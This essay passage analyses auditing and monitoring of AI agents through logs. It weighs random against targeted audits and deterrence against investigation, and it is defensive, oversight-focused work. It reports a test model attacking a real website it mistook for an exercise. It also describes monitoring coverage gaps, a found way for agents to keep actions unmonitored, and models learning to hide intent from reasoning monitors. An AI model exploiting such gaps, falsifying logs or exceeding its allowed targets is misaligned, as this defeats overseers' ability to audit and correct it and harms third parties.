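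A random audit would probably have missed all three runs. If Anthropic had checked 1% of the 141,006 runs, the chance of including any of the three would have been about 3%. Random samples are good for estimating how often something common happens, or for keeping agents uncertain about whether they will be checked. Finding three runs among that many requires searching them all, which would cost more than $40 million at $300 a run. Such a search therefore has to be cheap and narrow, for example looking only for connections to outside systems.

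Audits that use less computation still raise false alarms. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a filter that decides when a language model should examine an agent's actions. In two simulated systems with several agents, the filter reduced the amount of text processed by 82% and 86% without missing anything that the full audit found. In a broader test, the filtered audit flagged 72.8% of the unsafe runs and 5.9% of the safe ones, compared with 81.5% and 11.8% for the full audit. Some of those flags occurred because the auditing model refused to assess harmful material. At a false-alarm rate of 5.9%, auditing Anthropic's collection would produce about 8,300 false alarms for three real cases.

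*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect a firm's violations. If people must review every flagged case and there are too few reviewers, partial investment in monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterrence. Each case also takes longer to review in a chain of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the reasoning behind one decision is spread over several agents and hand-overs, so no single log contains all of it.

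Checks can also leave some activity uncovered. In October 2026 METR reported on a test of the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. According to CNA, METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as powerful was eligible for monitoring, meaning the system could examine it. The estimate does not measure how much misconduct the system would catch. In Gans and Holden's terms, an agent that could tell its traffic was in the remaining 6% to 25% would know it faced no audit. METR also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

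### Deterrence or repair

For AI agents, the case for using records to investigate what happened and repair the damage is currently stronger than the case for using them to deter misconduct. Deterrence depends on agents knowing that somebody may read the records. It is attractive because a lost payment is hard to recover, and because checking a small random sample can influence every agent at once.

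Deterrence works only on an agent that knows it is breaking a rule. SC Media describes a test that the security firm Irregular ran for OpenAI, in which the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website. The model attacked the real site, believing it was still inside the exercise. The threat of a penalty would not have stopped it, nor would it stop a subagent that unknowingly takes a wrong account number from a fraudulent web page. Closing off the test's internet access would have prevented the attack without relying on deterrence.

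Records help investigators whatever the agent's motives and whether or not it knew they existed. Anthropic's stored runs allowed it to warn organisations that had noticed nothing. Irregular traced its customers' separate disclosures to one faulty scenario, fixed the scenario and notified those affected. The SC Media commentary recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of the configuration and network access of every run, so that a customer can ask months later whether its tests used a version that proved unsafe.

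Using a log to deter misconduct can also conflict with using it to investigate misconduct. If a provider penalises whatever it finds in a log, the agent has a reason to falsify the log. Reserving a copy for investigators removes that reason but gives up the deterrence. A recorder that the agent cannot access avoids this choice for actions, but not for reasoning, because the agent writes the reasoning itself. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites earlier work showing that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intent. It is therefore sensible to base penalties on actions captured by an outside recorder and to leave the reasoning to investigators.

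Gans and Holden's assumptions fit firms better than they fit agents. The checking firm in the invoice example can lose money, expects to be in business next year and knows what its contract forbids. If the company began auditing its answers at random, the firm might stop using unreliable look-ups. Or it might leave the subagent out of its records, which would take almost no effort and which even co-signed hand-overs would not reveal. The company should therefore base its audits on evidence the firm cannot rewrite, such as the paid directory's own record of whether anyone searched for the supplier that day.
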